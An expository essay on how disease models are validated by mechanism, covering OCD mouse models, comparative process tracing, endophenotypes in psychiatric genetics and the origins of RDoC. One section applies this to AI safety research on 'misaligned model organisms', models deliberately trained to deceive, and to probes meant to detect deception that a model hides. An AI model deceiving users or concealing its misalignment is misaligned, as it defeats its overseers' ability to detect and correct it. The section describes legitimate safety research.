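# Validating disease models and misaligned AI models by their mechanisms

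## What it means to validate a disease model by its mechanism

A disease model is an animal or other system that researchers alter or choose to reproduce part of a human illness. They use it because finding the cause of an illness tends to require experiments that aren't allowed on patients, such as deleting a gene before birth. The target is the system they want to learn about, usually human patients. Extrapolation means inferring that a finding in the model also holds in the target.

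Mice that lack the gene *Sapap3*, which codes for a protein on the receiving side of the junctions between neurons, are often used as a model of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people feel driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking. From the age of four to six months, these mice groom themselves far more than normal mice do, in repetitive bouts, and they twitch and show signs of anxiety. Validating the model by its mechanism means showing that the process that keeps the mice grooming also keeps a patient washing. Some evidence suggests that it does. The mice have impaired connections in a circuit that links the cortex to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in habits, and in patients who improved after magnetic stimulation of the brain, excessive connectivity between cortex and striatum decreased. These findings point to the same circuit in both species but don't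 yet show that it has the same fault. *Premorbid characteristics of the SAPAP3 mouse model of obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Lazar, Brownstien and colleagues, 2025) sets out this evidence and still describes the model as "not definitively validated".

A second mouse model, which lacks the gene *Hoxb8*, also grooms compulsively, until it loses hair and damages its skin. In the brain, only the immune cells called microglia use this gene. According to the review *Microglial Dysregulation in OCD, Tourette Syndrome, and PANDAS*, transplanting normal bone marrow into these mice restocks the brain with healthy microglia and corrects the behaviour, while transplanting marrow from the mutants makes normal mice over-groom. So the excessive grooming starts at the synapse in the first model and in the immune system in the second, though the two routes may meet further along, and human OCD may also have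 several causes. Researchers have also described repetitive grooming in models of autism, Tourette syndrome and Rett syndrome, so the behaviour does not by itself show which illness the animal models.

Human genetics gives modestly more support to *Sapap3* than to *Hoxb8*. Patients with OCD carry rare variants of *Sapap3* more often than other people do, as the review *SAPAP Scaffold Proteins* reports, but some of those variants are more common in hair-pulling and other grooming disorders than in OCD. Another review, *Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, does not include *Hoxb8* among the core synaptic genes identified in studies of patients. Neither mouse is close to the genetics of a typical patient. Each lacks a single gene, whereas *Genome-wide analyses identify 30 loci associated with obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Strom, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) tied the illness to 30 regions of the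 genome.

### Symptoms, mechanism and treatment

Most researchers who judge animal models of mental illness start from three criteria that Paul Willner proposed in 1984. Face validity is resemblance between the model's symptoms and the patient's. Predictive validity, in its usual sense, is success in predicting which treatments will work in patients. Construct validity covers theories of the illness and its outside causes as well as its inner workings. *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* (Belzung and Lemoine, 2011) separated the mechanism from the rest of construct validity. Mechanistic validity is resemblance between the processes that produce the symptoms in the model and those that produce them in the patient.

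They also insist that researchers judge mechanism and symptoms independently. A symptom comes from one mechanism interacting with many others in the same body, so an identical fault in the serotonin system could make a rat and a person behave quite differently. Conversely, the two grooming mice behave similarly but have different faults. A shared response to treatment doesn't prove a shared mechanism either. Fluoxetine, an antidepressant also prescribed for OCD, reduces grooming and anxiety in the *Sapap3* mouse and eases anxiety-like behaviour in the *Hoxb8* mouse.

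An older model of depression shows how far an animal can get without a confirmed mechanism. In the psychologist Martin Seligman's experiments, dogs that had received electric shocks they could not escape later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. Van den Berg (2022), in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, goes through Willner's assessment of this "learned helplessness". Antidepressants of several kinds reversed it, and drugs that do not help depressed people did not. The animals' symptoms resembled those of depression, but learned helplessness is also associated with other psychiatric disorders. For screening new antidepressants, that record is pretty good. For finding out what depression is, it leaves the main claim open, since the theory behind the model holds that depression comes from a belief that one is helpless, and nobody can ask the dog. (Trouble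 of this kind is one reason many researchers now model endophenotypes, heritable traits that lie between genes and an illness, in place of whole illnesses.)

Two mechanisms can count as the same without being chemically identical. The main stress hormone is cortisol in people and corticosterone in rodents, and Belzung and Lemoine accept the match because the two hormones have the same function. So a claim that two mechanisms are the same is always made at some level of description, which has to be fine enough to reveal any difference that would change the outcome.

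### Comparing the process stage by stage

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel built a method called comparative process tracing on that last condition. Researchers first work out the chain of events in the model, from cause to outcome. They then compare the model with the target at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. If those stages match, researchers apply the conclusion from the model to the target.

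Steel's running example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on food. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, retells the example. Aflatoxin causes cancer in rats, and people who eat more of it have more cancer. But something else could explain that correlation, and researchers may not feed people a suspected carcinogen to find out. Aflatoxin did not cause cancer in the mouse studies Steel drew on, although infant mice do develop tumours, so rats and mice differ in degree. Researchers therefore need to work out whether people respond more like rats or like mice.

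The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. The first is similar in mice, rats and humans, though faster in mice. In the second, mice neutralise the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rat liver cells, the product that isn't neutralised binds to DNA and leads to a particular mutation, which also appears in human cells exposed to aflatoxin in a dish. Rats fed aflatoxin carry this mutation in the genes that drive their tumours, and unexposed rats do not. People resembled rats at every stage that researchers could examine. Human cells showed more of the DNA damage than rat cells, so Steel treats the effect in rats as a lower bound on the effect in people. Trott fairly objects that this compares human cells in a dish with cells in living rats.

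Steel called the obvious objection to this procedure the extrapolator's circle. Researchers use a model because they cannot study the target properly, but to validate the model they have to know that its mechanism matches the target's. If they knew the target's mechanism that well, they would hardly need the model. Critics of animal research have used this argument to claim that extrapolation is either unjustified or pointless.

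Steel replies that researchers need to check only some stages. In a chain X → A → B → C → Y, where X affects Y only through C, a difference between model and target at A or B can affect Y only by changing C. If researchers find that C responds similarly to X in the model and the target, and that Y responds similarly to C, they can leave A and B unexamined. They therefore need only partial knowledge of the target, which is often all they have.

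This answers the circle as critics usually state it, but it relies on somebody knowing where to look for differences between the model and the target. Toxicologists compare metabolism first because they know from long experience that species differ there. In a new field nobody has that experience. The alternative, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that findings carry over unless there is a known reason they should not. Trott points out that this, oddly, makes extrapolation easier the less anyone knows about the model and the target. Trott concludes from the book that many extrapolations in biology and the social sciences, perhaps most, are premature.

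The chain of steps in a model can also match the chain in humans while something outside it makes the inference from one to the other wrong. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, a chapter published in 2020, describes the 2006 trial of TGN1412, an antibody that switches on certain immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The outer part of the receptor is identical in monkeys and humans, but six volunteers had a violent, runaway immune reaction to one five-hundredth of the dose that had been harmless in monkeys. The suggested explanation is that the human cells that drove the reaction carry CD28 and the equivalent monkey cells lack it, so people had the monkeys' mechanism plus a second one. The chapter calls it masking when a second mechanism links the same cause and effect and cancels or distorts what the first one does. Checking the first chain will not reveal the second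 mechanism, however thorough the check is.

A disagreement between species can reveal a difference in mechanism. Compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering statins, blocked its target enzyme in cell cultures in the 1970s but had almost no effect on cholesterol in living rats. On results alone, the rat experiments counted against the drug, and the Japanese company Sankyo nearly dropped it. Its discoverer, Akira Endo, kept working on the mechanism and found that the rat's liver makes more of the enzyme to compensate, which suggested that the drug would work in species without that response. It worked in dogs and monkeys, and statins are now a standard preventive treatment for heart disease.

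### What common ancestry adds

Comparative process tracing still requires researchers to examine the target's mechanism at some stages, but common descent gives biologists a reason to expect a match at stages that nobody has examined. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, argue that a laboratory species differs in this respect from a theoretical model such as a set of equations for predators and prey. A modeller builds the equations to share chosen features with the target, whereas a fruit fly is a member of the larger class that biologists want to know about.

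If the model and its close relatives share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and if the target descends from the same ancestor, it has probably kept the trait. Levy and Currie illustrate this with the colossal squid, which is too rare and lives too deep for anyone to measure its metabolism. Two biologists estimated it from smaller squid of the same family and concluded that the animal needs little food and probably ambushes its prey. The reasoning is safest for basic machinery such as cell division or heredity, because evolution works by small changes to what is already there and each intermediate form has to survive.

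Shared ancestry is weaker evidence for anything that has changed since the lineages split. Rats and mice are equally distant relatives of humans, so ancestry could not have shown which of them handles aflatoxin as people do. For compactin, ancestry would have favored rats over dogs because rats are more closely related to humans, but dogs were the better model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that shared ancestry is also a less secure basis when the organism and target have lived in different environments. Laboratory mice and psychiatric patients plainly have lived in different environments.

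### Misaligned models as disease models

AI safety researchers have borrowed this method and its vocabulary. A language model, the core of today's chatbots and AI agents, is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It is misaligned if it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving its users. A misaligned model organism is an AI model that researchers train or prompt to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. They often do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In this section's terms, the model organism is a disease model with planted misalignment, and its target is any AI system whose misalignment arose unplanned from ordinary training.

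The internals here are activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is deceptive. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Researchers can also look for an activation direction, a pattern in the numbers that corresponds to a concept or tendency. Steering adds that pattern while the model runs, and ablation removes it. Both test whether the pattern affects the model's behavior, much as the marrow transplants tested the role of microglia by putting healthy cells into sick mice and faulty cells into healthy ones.

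Common descent has a rough counterpart in AI. A fine-tuned copy inherits what the original model learned, so it is reasonable to expect both to represent lying in much the same way. Models from different companies share less, mainly similar designs and overlapping training text. But even shared ancestry is weak evidence that the misbehaviour works the same way in both models, because one acquired it from examples that researchers picked and the other would acquire it through ordinary training.

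The extrapolator's circle also takes a different form for AI models. Researchers with full access to a model can record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a patient's brain. But they may lack a case of the target, because a model that hides its misalignment is hard to recognise as misaligned. Until somebody recognises one, researchers have nothing to compare with the planted version. They also have little of the experience toxicologists have of where differences tend to arise.

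Whether similar misbehaviour is enough, or the internals must also match, probably depends on how the model will be used. A company that wants to rehearse its response to catching a model lying may need only a model that lies. Someone who trains a probe on deliberately planted deception, hoping to detect deception that nobody planted, needs both kinds to produce the same pattern in the activations.

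## Endophenotypes: measurable traits between genes and illness

Psychiatrists who wanted to match an animal to a patient by mechanism needed something inside the patient to compare with the animal. Doctors base a diagnosis on what patients report and how they behave, so it doesn't identify such a feature. Some geneticists therefore turned to endophenotypes, simpler traits that a laboratory can measure and that run in the same families as the illness. One example in schizophrenia is a tendency to glance at a light after being told to look away from it.

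Researchers hoped endophenotypes would make the genes for mental illness easier to find, and would also reveal a step in the process that leads from gene to illness. The first hope has largely failed. Whether a given endophenotype is a step in that process is a separate, causal question that family studies can't easily answer.

### From grasshoppers to schizophrenia

The word "endophenotype" comes from insect biology. A phenotype is any observable characteristic of an organism. In 1966 the biologists John and Lewis argued that the geographical distribution of grasshoppers depended on a feature nobody could see from the outside, which they named the endophenotype. In the early 1970s Irving Gottesman and James Shields, who studied the genetics of schizophrenia, borrowed the word for internal traits that a biochemical test or a microscope might reveal.

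The term then went almost unused for about thirty years. Gottesman and Gould (2003), in *The Endophenotype Concept in Psychiatry*, counted 16 entries for it in the medical database MEDLINE before 2000 and 62 in the following three years. By then, gene searches based on diagnoses had mostly been disappointing.

Gottesman and Gould defined endophenotypes as measurable components, invisible to the unaided eye, that lie on the pathway between genes and a disease. Such a component could be a brain response, an anatomical feature or a score on a memory test. They reasoned that a narrow trait probably depends on fewer genes than a whole illness, which should make those genes easier to find.

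Cardiology had already shown how well this could work. Long QT syndrome causes fainting and sudden death, but some relatives who carry a faulty gene never have symptoms, so sorting a family by symptoms puts them in the wrong group. Far more carriers have a long QT interval, a stretch of the heartbeat that an electrocardiogram records, than have symptoms. As Gottesman and Gould recount, researchers sorted families by the interval, found the genes, and then altered those genes in mice to study the disease. But one faulty gene is usually enough to cause long QT syndrome, and in 2003 nobody knew how far the genetics of schizophrenia differed from that pattern.

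Gottesman and Gould listed four criteria for an endophenotype and a fifth for illnesses with complex inheritance. Errors on the antisaccade task meet these criteria fairly well. In this task, a target appears suddenly to one side and the person has to look to the opposite side. Looking at the target first is an error. Coors, Imtiaz and colleagues (2023) collected the evidence below in *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia are associated with oculomotor endophenotypes*.

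1. The trait goes with the illness in the population. Patients with schizophrenia make more antisaccade errors than healthy people do.
2. The trait is heritable. Studies put the heritability of antisaccade measures at moderate to high.
3. The trait is present whether or not the illness is active. People's scores are fairly stable over time, which fits, although it isn't direct proof that a patient's score stays the same between a psychotic episode and recovery.
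4. Within families, the trait and the illness occur together. Patients show larger impairments than relatives who are well.
5. Relatives who are well have the trait more often than the general population does. Parents, siblings and children of patients show impairments like the patients' own, only smaller.

Smooth pursuit is the ability to follow a moving dot steadily with the eyes. Gottesman and Gould reported a deficit in this ability in about 40% to 80% of patients with schizophrenia, 25% to 45% of their close relatives and under 10% of healthy people.

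*Schizophrenia endophenotypes* (Garcia, Aliste and Soto, 2026) still uses the same five criteria and counts eye-movement measures among the established endophenotypes. However, it describes a recent experiment in which patients did worse than healthy people on the antisaccade task, while patients' siblings stood out on a different task, looking at a remembered location. Patients with other psychotic disorders also make antisaccade errors.

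### Mediators and markers

None of the five criteria requires the trait to help cause the illness, although Gottesman and Gould's definition places it on the pathway to illness. Kendler and Neale (2010) pointed out in *Endophenotype* that two quite different causal models satisfy the usual criteria.

In the mediational model, genes affect the trait and the trait affects the illness:

genes → trait → illness

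All the genetic risk passes through the trait, which is a mediator. In the liability-index model, the same genes affect the trait and the illness by separate routes:

trait ← genes → illness

Here the trait is a marker of how much genetic risk a person carries, and it need not help cause the illness.

The healthy sister of a patient with schizophrenia probably carries some of the same risk variants. If antisaccade errors are a mediator, those variants raise her error rate, and whatever causes the errors also raises her risk of schizophrenia. If the errors are a marker, the variants raise her error rate and her risk separately. Either way, she makes more errors than an unrelated person, and her error rate helps to predict whether she will fall ill. Because families show the same pattern under both models, a trait can meet the fourth and fifth criteria without having any causal role.

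If a drug or training lowered her error rate, her risk of schizophrenia would also fall under the mediational model. Under the liability-index model, there is no reason to expect this, because the genes that raise her risk would still do so by another route. Changing the trait therefore tests whether it is a mediator or a marker. Kendler and Neale call it "devilishly difficult" to design powerful experiments of this kind in humans. Researchers can rarely change an endophenotype directly, and because schizophrenia is uncommon, they would have to treat many healthy people and then wait to see who became ill.

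Kendler and Neale also describe arrangements between these extremes. The illness may affect the trait, as when psychosis impairs attention that may already have been poor. Part of the genetic risk may pass through the trait while the rest bypasses it. Or a biological pathway may fork after several shared steps, with one branch leading to the trait and the other to the illness. In that case, an animal that reproduced the trait might have the shared steps but none of the later ones that make people ill.

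Twin studies can sometimes distinguish between the models without an experiment. Kendler, Neale and Kessler (1993) tested neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions strongly, as a possible route to major depression. They studied 1,733 women from twin pairs in Virginia. The women completed a personality questionnaire, and 15 months later they completed another and were interviewed about depression over the past year.

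From the twin data, the researchers attributed about 70% of the correlation between neuroticism and the liability to depression to genes that affect both, and 20% to environmental factors that affect both. They attributed the remaining 10% to depression itself, which raised neuroticism during an episode and left it somewhat raised afterwards. That leaves little or none of the correlation to be explained by an effect of neuroticism on depression, even though neuroticism predicted depression among women who reported no earlier episode, as a mediator would. About 45% of the genetic liability to depression was not shared with neuroticism.

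Kendler and Neale, who had not expected this, rejected the mediational model in favour of the liability-index model. After a later twin study, Kendler described neuroticism in an announcement from Virginia Commonwealth University (2006) as "an index of the genetic liability to depression". The 1993 result comes from fitting models to observational data from women only, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. It is strong evidence against the idea that all the genetic risk runs through neuroticism, but weaker evidence against a small causal contribution. Neuroticism had looked like a plausible cause of depression, and applying the familial criteria would not have exposed the problem.

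### How measurement error can hide a good endophenotype

A mediator can also fail a genetic test that it should pass. In the mediational model with perfect measurement, genes must affect the trait more strongly than they affect the illness. Suppose the path from genes to the trait has strength a and the path from the trait to the illness has strength β, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The genes' effect on the illness is then a·β, which is less than a because β is below 1.

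Researchers don't observe the true trait or the true illness, though. They have a test score and a diagnosis, and each follows the real thing imperfectly. Call the accuracy of the test λEP, for the endophenotype, and the accuracy of the diagnosis λPD, for the psychiatric disorder. Strengths multiply along a chain of causes, which gives:

- observed genetic effect on the trait = a·λEP
- observed genetic effect on the disorder = a·β·λPD

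The trait gives the stronger signal only if a·λEP > a·β·λPD. Dividing both sides by a leaves:

λEP > β·λPD

(The archived manuscript of Kendler and Neale's paper prints this inequality with the sign reversed, which contradicts both the algebra and their own discussion.)

The calculation requires each measurement's accuracy, λ, which is its correlation with the true value. Studies usually publish reliability instead, the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. If both measurements have accuracy λ, their correlation is λ × λ, so λ is the square root of the reliability.

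Kendler and Neale cite reliabilities below 0.30 for some functional brain-imaging tasks, and 0.94 for diagnoses in an Irish family study of schizophrenia, which were based on long interviews and hospital records. The square roots of 0.30 and 0.94 are about 0.55 and 0.97. If β is 0.6, then β·λPD is 0.58 for the diagnosis, slightly higher than the brain scan's 0.55. A researcher who ignored measurement error would conclude that the brain response can't lie on the path to schizophrenia, even though all the genetic risk in this example passes through it.

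A trait has to be measured rather badly to lose its genetic advantage over the diagnosis. With the same diagnosis and a β (the trait's effect on the illness) of 0.6, the trait keeps its advantage if its reliability is above about 0.34. Structural scans measure cortical thickness with a reliability above 0.95, which is easily enough. But the required reliability rises with β. At a β of 0.9 it is about 0.76, and a common test of sustained attention had a reliability of only 0.65 over a year in patients with schizophrenia. So a trait with a strong effect on the illness, presumably the kind researchers most want, has the smallest genetic advantage and loses it most easily.

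A diagnosis can be less reliable than a laboratory measure. In a Virginia study, the long-term reliability of interviews about lifetime depression was only 0.43, compared with 0.69 for a short neuroticism questionnaire over a similar period. Kendler and Neale recommend measuring both the trait and the disorder more than once so that researchers can estimate the errors and correct for them.

Under the liability-index model, genes affect the trait and the illness through separate paths, and either path can be the stronger. Even a perfectly measured trait may therefore be less closely tied to the genes than the illness is.

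### The search for larger genetic effects

By 2007 there were enough genetic studies to check whether endophenotypes were simpler. Flint and Munafò (2007), in *The endophenotype concept in psychiatric genetics*, pooled the studies and found that individual genes had no larger effects on endophenotypes than on other traits. Research on model organisms did not support the idea either.

Goldman and Ducci (2007), in *Deconstruction of Vulnerability to Complex Diseases*, came to the opposite view in the same year. They compared disease genes, found in very large samples, with replicated genes for intermediate traits, and judged the effects on the traits to be larger. Such a comparison can easily mislead because small studies detect an effect only when it happens to look large. If any of the trait genes came from smaller samples, their effects would have been overestimated.

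An apparent link between a gene and an endophenotype may not hold up when studies are pooled, as happened with *COMT*, a gene Gottesman and Gould had discussed at length. The gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, a signalling chemical that many researchers connect with schizophrenia. One common version of the gene makes the enzyme four times as active. People with that version seemed to do worse on a working-memory task and to have a slightly higher risk of schizophrenia, so working memory looked like the link between gene and illness. When researchers later pooled the cognitive studies, they found no association between the gene and most of the measures, and a very small one with IQ.

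A Minnesota group led by Iacono then ran a test that avoided many of these problems. *Endophenotypes in psychiatric disease* (Iacono, 2018) describes how the group took 17 endophenotypes from five laboratory procedures, which recorded resting brain waves, brain responses during a visual task, antisaccade errors, blinking when startled, and the skin's electrical response to arousal. The more than 4,900 participants were twins and family members who were not selected for illness and broadly represented the state's population. The group chose its analyses in advance, applied the same ones to all 17 measures, and published all the results together, which made it hard for a chance finding to appear on its own.

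The 17 measures were heritable, and common genetic variants accounted for part of that heritability. But the group could not confirm any of the specific genes that earlier studies had reported. The strongest effect it found, on antisaccade errors, explained less than 1% of the variation between people, and Iacono considers even that figure inflated.

The P300, an electrical response that the brain produces about 300 milliseconds after an unexpected event, did no better. It is one of the most studied endophenotypes and has been linked to more than half a dozen disorders. Researchers would need over 20,000 people to establish the largest effect on it that the Minnesota group saw. Iacono concluded that endophenotypes are about as genetically complex as the illnesses they are associated with. That makes them an inefficient way to find genes, since a laboratory session costs far more than using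 a diagnosis a clinic has already made.

A sample of 4,900 is small for this kind of work, so the Minnesota result can't rule out modest advantages. Munafò and Flint (2014), in *The genetic architecture of psychophysiological phenotypes*, thought the sample was too small to detect common variants reliably, but they drew much the same lesson as Iacono. They cited a variant that affects the volume of the skull's interior. Each copy accounted for just 0.58% of that volume, and researchers needed 21,151 people to find it.

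Endophenotypes have since had partial success in larger samples. Matoba, Love and Stein (2020), in *Evaluating brain structure traits as endophenotypes using polygenicity and discoverability*, used published genome-wide association studies, which search the whole genome for variants associated with a trait. They estimated how many variants affect each of 91 traits and disorders, and how large the effects are. Compared with psychiatric disorders as a group, the thickness and surface area of the cortex depended on fewer variants with larger effects, though the estimate for total surface area was still nearly 10,000 variants. They projected that researchers would need about 8 million people to find essentially all the common variants that affect surface area, and more than 20 million for depression.

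The advantage in effect size came mainly from depression and was no longer significant when Matoba and colleagues removed depression from the psychiatric group. Schizophrenia involved more variants than cortical surface area did, but bipolar disorder, autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder did not differ clearly from cortical surface area. The brain studies were also much smaller on average than the studies of behavioural traits. Smaller studies tend to exaggerate effects, although Matoba and colleagues expect their estimates to be roughly right. They also saw signs of the measurement problem, because brain regions that scans measured less reliably showed smaller genetic effects, though this pattern came mostly from three small regions.

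Their projections concern only how easily researchers can find the genes for a trait. Matoba and colleagues add that a trait can explain an illness only if the two share genetic influences and there is evidence of mediation. No study had yet found a significant genetic correlation between schizophrenia and brain structure, so even the shared influence had not been shown. Surface area may well be easier to study than schizophrenia but have little to do with it.

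### Shared genes and causal tests

Once large studies had found many of the variants for schizophrenia, researchers could ask whether those variants also affect an endophenotype. Coors and colleagues did this with 2,956 adults in Bonn, none of whom had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or psychosis. They calculated each person's polygenic risk score for schizophrenia, which adds up the small effects of many variants. People with higher scores made more antisaccade errors, but the scores made no difference on a control task in which people looked at the target.

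The risk scores explained at most 0.22% of the variation in any eye movement, partly because they capture only some of the genetic risk. The link with antisaccade errors disappeared under two of the five ways of building the score. The few significant results for smooth pursuit were the opposite of what was expected, with higher genetic risk associated with slightly better tracking. These results modestly support antisaccade errors as an index of risk, and they are equally consistent with the errors being a mediator or a marker.

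Twin researchers have turned the criteria into statistical thresholds. *Transdiagnostic Neurocognitive Endophenotypes for Schizophrenia, Bipolar I Disorder* (Kravariti, Fragkaki and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 1,050 twins and siblings from Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands, of whom 257 had schizophrenia, another psychosis or bipolar I disorder. To qualify as an endophenotype, a cognitive measure had to be heritable and correlate with the diagnosis, and shared genes had to account for a significant part of that correlation. IQ and spatial working memory qualified for both schizophrenia and bipolar I disorder, while several other measures qualified for schizophrenia alone.

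A trait can qualify as an endophenotype and still share little genetic variation with the illness. The genetic correlation between IQ and schizophrenia had a magnitude of 0.18, so they share about 3% of their genetic variation (the square of the correlation). For spatial working memory, the correlation was 0.36, or about 13% shared, with a very wide margin of error. When Kravariti and colleagues compared the healthy twins and siblings of patients with people from unaffected pairs, only the difference in IQ was statistically significant. IQ's genetic overlap with schizophrenia is low, though, and Kendler and Neale had warned that a trait with a low genetic correlation is a poor guide to a person's genetic risk for the disorder.

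None of this distinguishes mediators from markers, so many researchers now use Mendelian randomization, which treats inheritance as a natural experiment. Children inherit versions of a gene from each parent at random, much as patients in a trial are randomly assigned to receive a drug. If a larger brain region causes depression, people who inherit variants for a larger region should have more depression. Researchers can also test the reverse, using variants for depression to see whether the illness alters the brain.

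Researchers have applied the method widely to brain scans. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 such studies from UK Biobank, a large British health database, in *Causal relationships involving brain imaging-derived phenotypes based on UKB imaging cohort*. In some of them, brain traits appeared to mediate between physical inactivity and major depression, so an endophenotype may lie on the path to illness from an environmental cause as well as from a gene. *Genetic Evidence Supporting a Role for Brain Region Volume* screened 83 brain volumes and 191 measures of resting brain activity and reported evidence that some of them contribute to depression. *Brain patterns linked to neuropsychiatric genetic risk mirror those seen in disease* examined 14 genetic risks and brain structure in 33,861 people from UK Biobank, and reported that the brain differences accompanying genetic risk resembled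 those in patients.

Both of Kendler and Neale's models would produce that resemblance, so the study added Mendelian randomization in both directions. But the method assumes that the chosen variants affect the illness only through the brain trait. This assumption is false in the liability-index model, where the variants reach the illness by another route. Researchers can look for warning signs, such as variants that give very different estimates of the same effect, but they can't rule out the other route. A positive result makes a trait a better candidate for a mediator, and is probably the best evidence available for traits that nobody can change directly.

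### Looser criteria

*Endophenotype 2.0* (2024) proposed a new definition of an endophenotype that covers any genetically influenced trait linked to a disease, its treatment or related events. The trait must be reliably measurable, it must be associated with the disease or a related event, and it must meet a condition called "genetic mediation", which is meant to separate causes from traits that merely share genes with the illness. The trait no longer has to be present when the illness is inactive. A person's response to a drug, or a change that appears only as the illness progresses, can now count.

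The new criteria are looser about timing and stricter about cause, and so far the looser timing seems to have had more effect. *Endophenotype Research in Epilepsy Across Time* scored studies of epilepsy under both sets of criteria. The pooled share that met all the criteria rose from 15.1% under the classical set to 54.7% under the new one. Another comparison in the same review shows a much smaller rise, from 43.4% to 58.5%. The review attributes the increase to the inclusion of traits that vary with the state of the illness and to newer kinds of evidence for heritability.

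The traits had not changed, and few studies have tested for mediation, so a strict requirement for it should have failed many traits that passed before. The pass rate rose instead, which suggests that the scoring accepted evidence of genetic influence where Kendler and Neale would have wanted evidence of cause. The wider definition may be useful in the clinic, where a marker that changes with treatment can be worth having, but it is less useful for understanding the mechanism.

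### What endophenotypes are still good for

Few defenders still argue that endophenotypes are a shortcut to genes. Munafò and Flint suggest instead that researchers first find the genes, using huge samples and cheap measures such as questionnaires, and then use intermediate traits to work out what those genes do.

Their example is smoking, where large studies had tied a cluster of nicotine receptor genes to the number of cigarettes people smoke. That number is a crude measure of nicotine intake because smokers differ in how deeply they inhale. Cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, is a better measure. A variant in the cluster explains 1% of the variation in cigarettes per day and 4% of the variation in cotinine. So a biological measure can give a stronger genetic signal, though here the gain seems to come largely from measuring nicotine intake more accurately.

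Iacono thinks endophenotypes could be useful for following young people at high risk, since a marker is enough for that purpose and some measures have predicted illness up to 12 years later. Of 36 electrical measures of the brain and body, half were associated with three to seven disorders each, although Gottesman and Shields had expected an endophenotype to belong to one disorder and help confirm its diagnosis. Iacono suggests using this overlap to study why disorders occur together and which risks they share.

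Tourette syndrome and OCD, for instance, often occur in the same person. In a large study of families with Tourette syndrome, obsessions with symmetry and order were associated with genetic risk for Tourette syndrome but not for OCD, although doctors would normally count them as OCD symptoms. Other researchers have used groups of endophenotypes to sort patients with psychosis into "biotypes" that cut across diagnoses. Garcia and colleagues hope that sorting patients by such measures will help doctors choose treatments. A marker could be enough for that purpose too, if it predicts who responds.

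People who build animal models like the approach because it gives them traits they can test in an animal. For example, van den Berg lists impaired working memory among the components of schizophrenia, and researchers can test memory in mice. Not every component carries over to other species. Most non-primate laboratory mammals lack smooth pursuit eye movements, whereas prepulse inhibition, a damping of the startle reflex, occurs across vertebrates.

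Iacono gives the example of the gene *CACNA1C*, which helps regulate the flow of calcium into cells. Human studies have repeatedly tied it to severe psychiatric disorders without showing how it raises the risk. When researchers switched the gene off in one type of forebrain neuron in mice, the animals did worse on tests of cognition and social behaviour. This is experimental evidence that the gene affects these traits, but whether the traits contribute to illness is still untested. If the matching human traits are only markers of illness, a drug that restores the mouse's memory may do nothing to prevent psychosis in a patient.

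## The Research Domain Criteria and the break with symptom-based diagnosis

Researchers looking for endophenotypes usually started with a diagnosis and assumed that patients who shared it had the same illness. If a diagnosis covers several illnesses with different causes, there may be no single trait on the causal path to all of them, and an animal model of "schizophrenia" has no single mechanism to match. Because of this possibility, the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the government's main funder of research on mental illness, began looking in 2008 for a way to study mental illness without starting from diagnoses.

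### Counting symptoms

American psychiatrists diagnose patients using the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). For most disorders, the manual lists symptoms and how many a patient must have, and it mostly leaves out causes. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) traces this approach to the third edition, published in 1980. Psychiatrists then had conflicting theories of mental illness and little data for choosing between them, so they settled for descriptions that doctors could apply consistently.

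To be diagnosed with major depression, a person needs at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and at least one of them must be depressed mood or loss of interest. The other seven symptoms are a change in appetite or weight, a change in sleep, agitation or slowed movement, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and thoughts of death.

A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including depressed mood or loss of interest. There are 256 combinations of five or more symptoms, but 29 of them include neither depressed mood nor loss of interest, which leaves 227 that count as major depression.

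Suppose one patient has depressed mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue. Another has loss of interest, oversleeping, feelings of worthlessness, poor concentration and thoughts of death. Both have major depression, but the only item they share on the diagnostic list is a change in sleep, and one sleeps too little while the other sleeps too much. This pair is extreme, since two patients with five symptoms each, drawn at random from the permitted combinations, would share just under three on average. Real patients probably overlap more because some symptoms, such as low mood, are very common.

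The cutoff of five symptoms has no deep justification. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the third edition, said that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." Doctors consider the risk of heart disease when they set the threshold for high blood pressure, but as Psychiatry at the Margins points out, DSM thresholds don't clearly optimise anything. A person with four symptoms doesn't get the diagnosis, however severe those symptoms are.

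Varied symptoms don't prove varied causes, since a single infection such as tuberculosis can attack the lungs or the spine. The more serious problem was that laboratory measures didn't match the diagnoses either. *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of psychosis in which 28% of patients with schizophrenia did not differ significantly from healthy people on cognitive measures, although many psychiatrists regard schizophrenia as a disorder of severe cognitive impairment. Among patients with psychotic bipolar disorder, usually classed as a mood disorder, 46% had moderate or severe cognitive impairment.

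### Starting from what a healthy brain does

NIMH's 2008 strategic plan included the goal of classifying mental disorders, for research purposes, by dimensions of behaviour and biology. That autumn Bruce Cuthbert, a clinical psychologist who hadn't heard about the goal, suggested a similar approach to the institute's director, Thomas Insel, at a conference. According to NIMH's *Revolutionizing the Study of Mental Disorders*, Cuthbert was soon leading the project. NIMH introduced the result in 2010 as the Research Domain Criteria, or RDoC, and held workshops with outside experts to work out the details.

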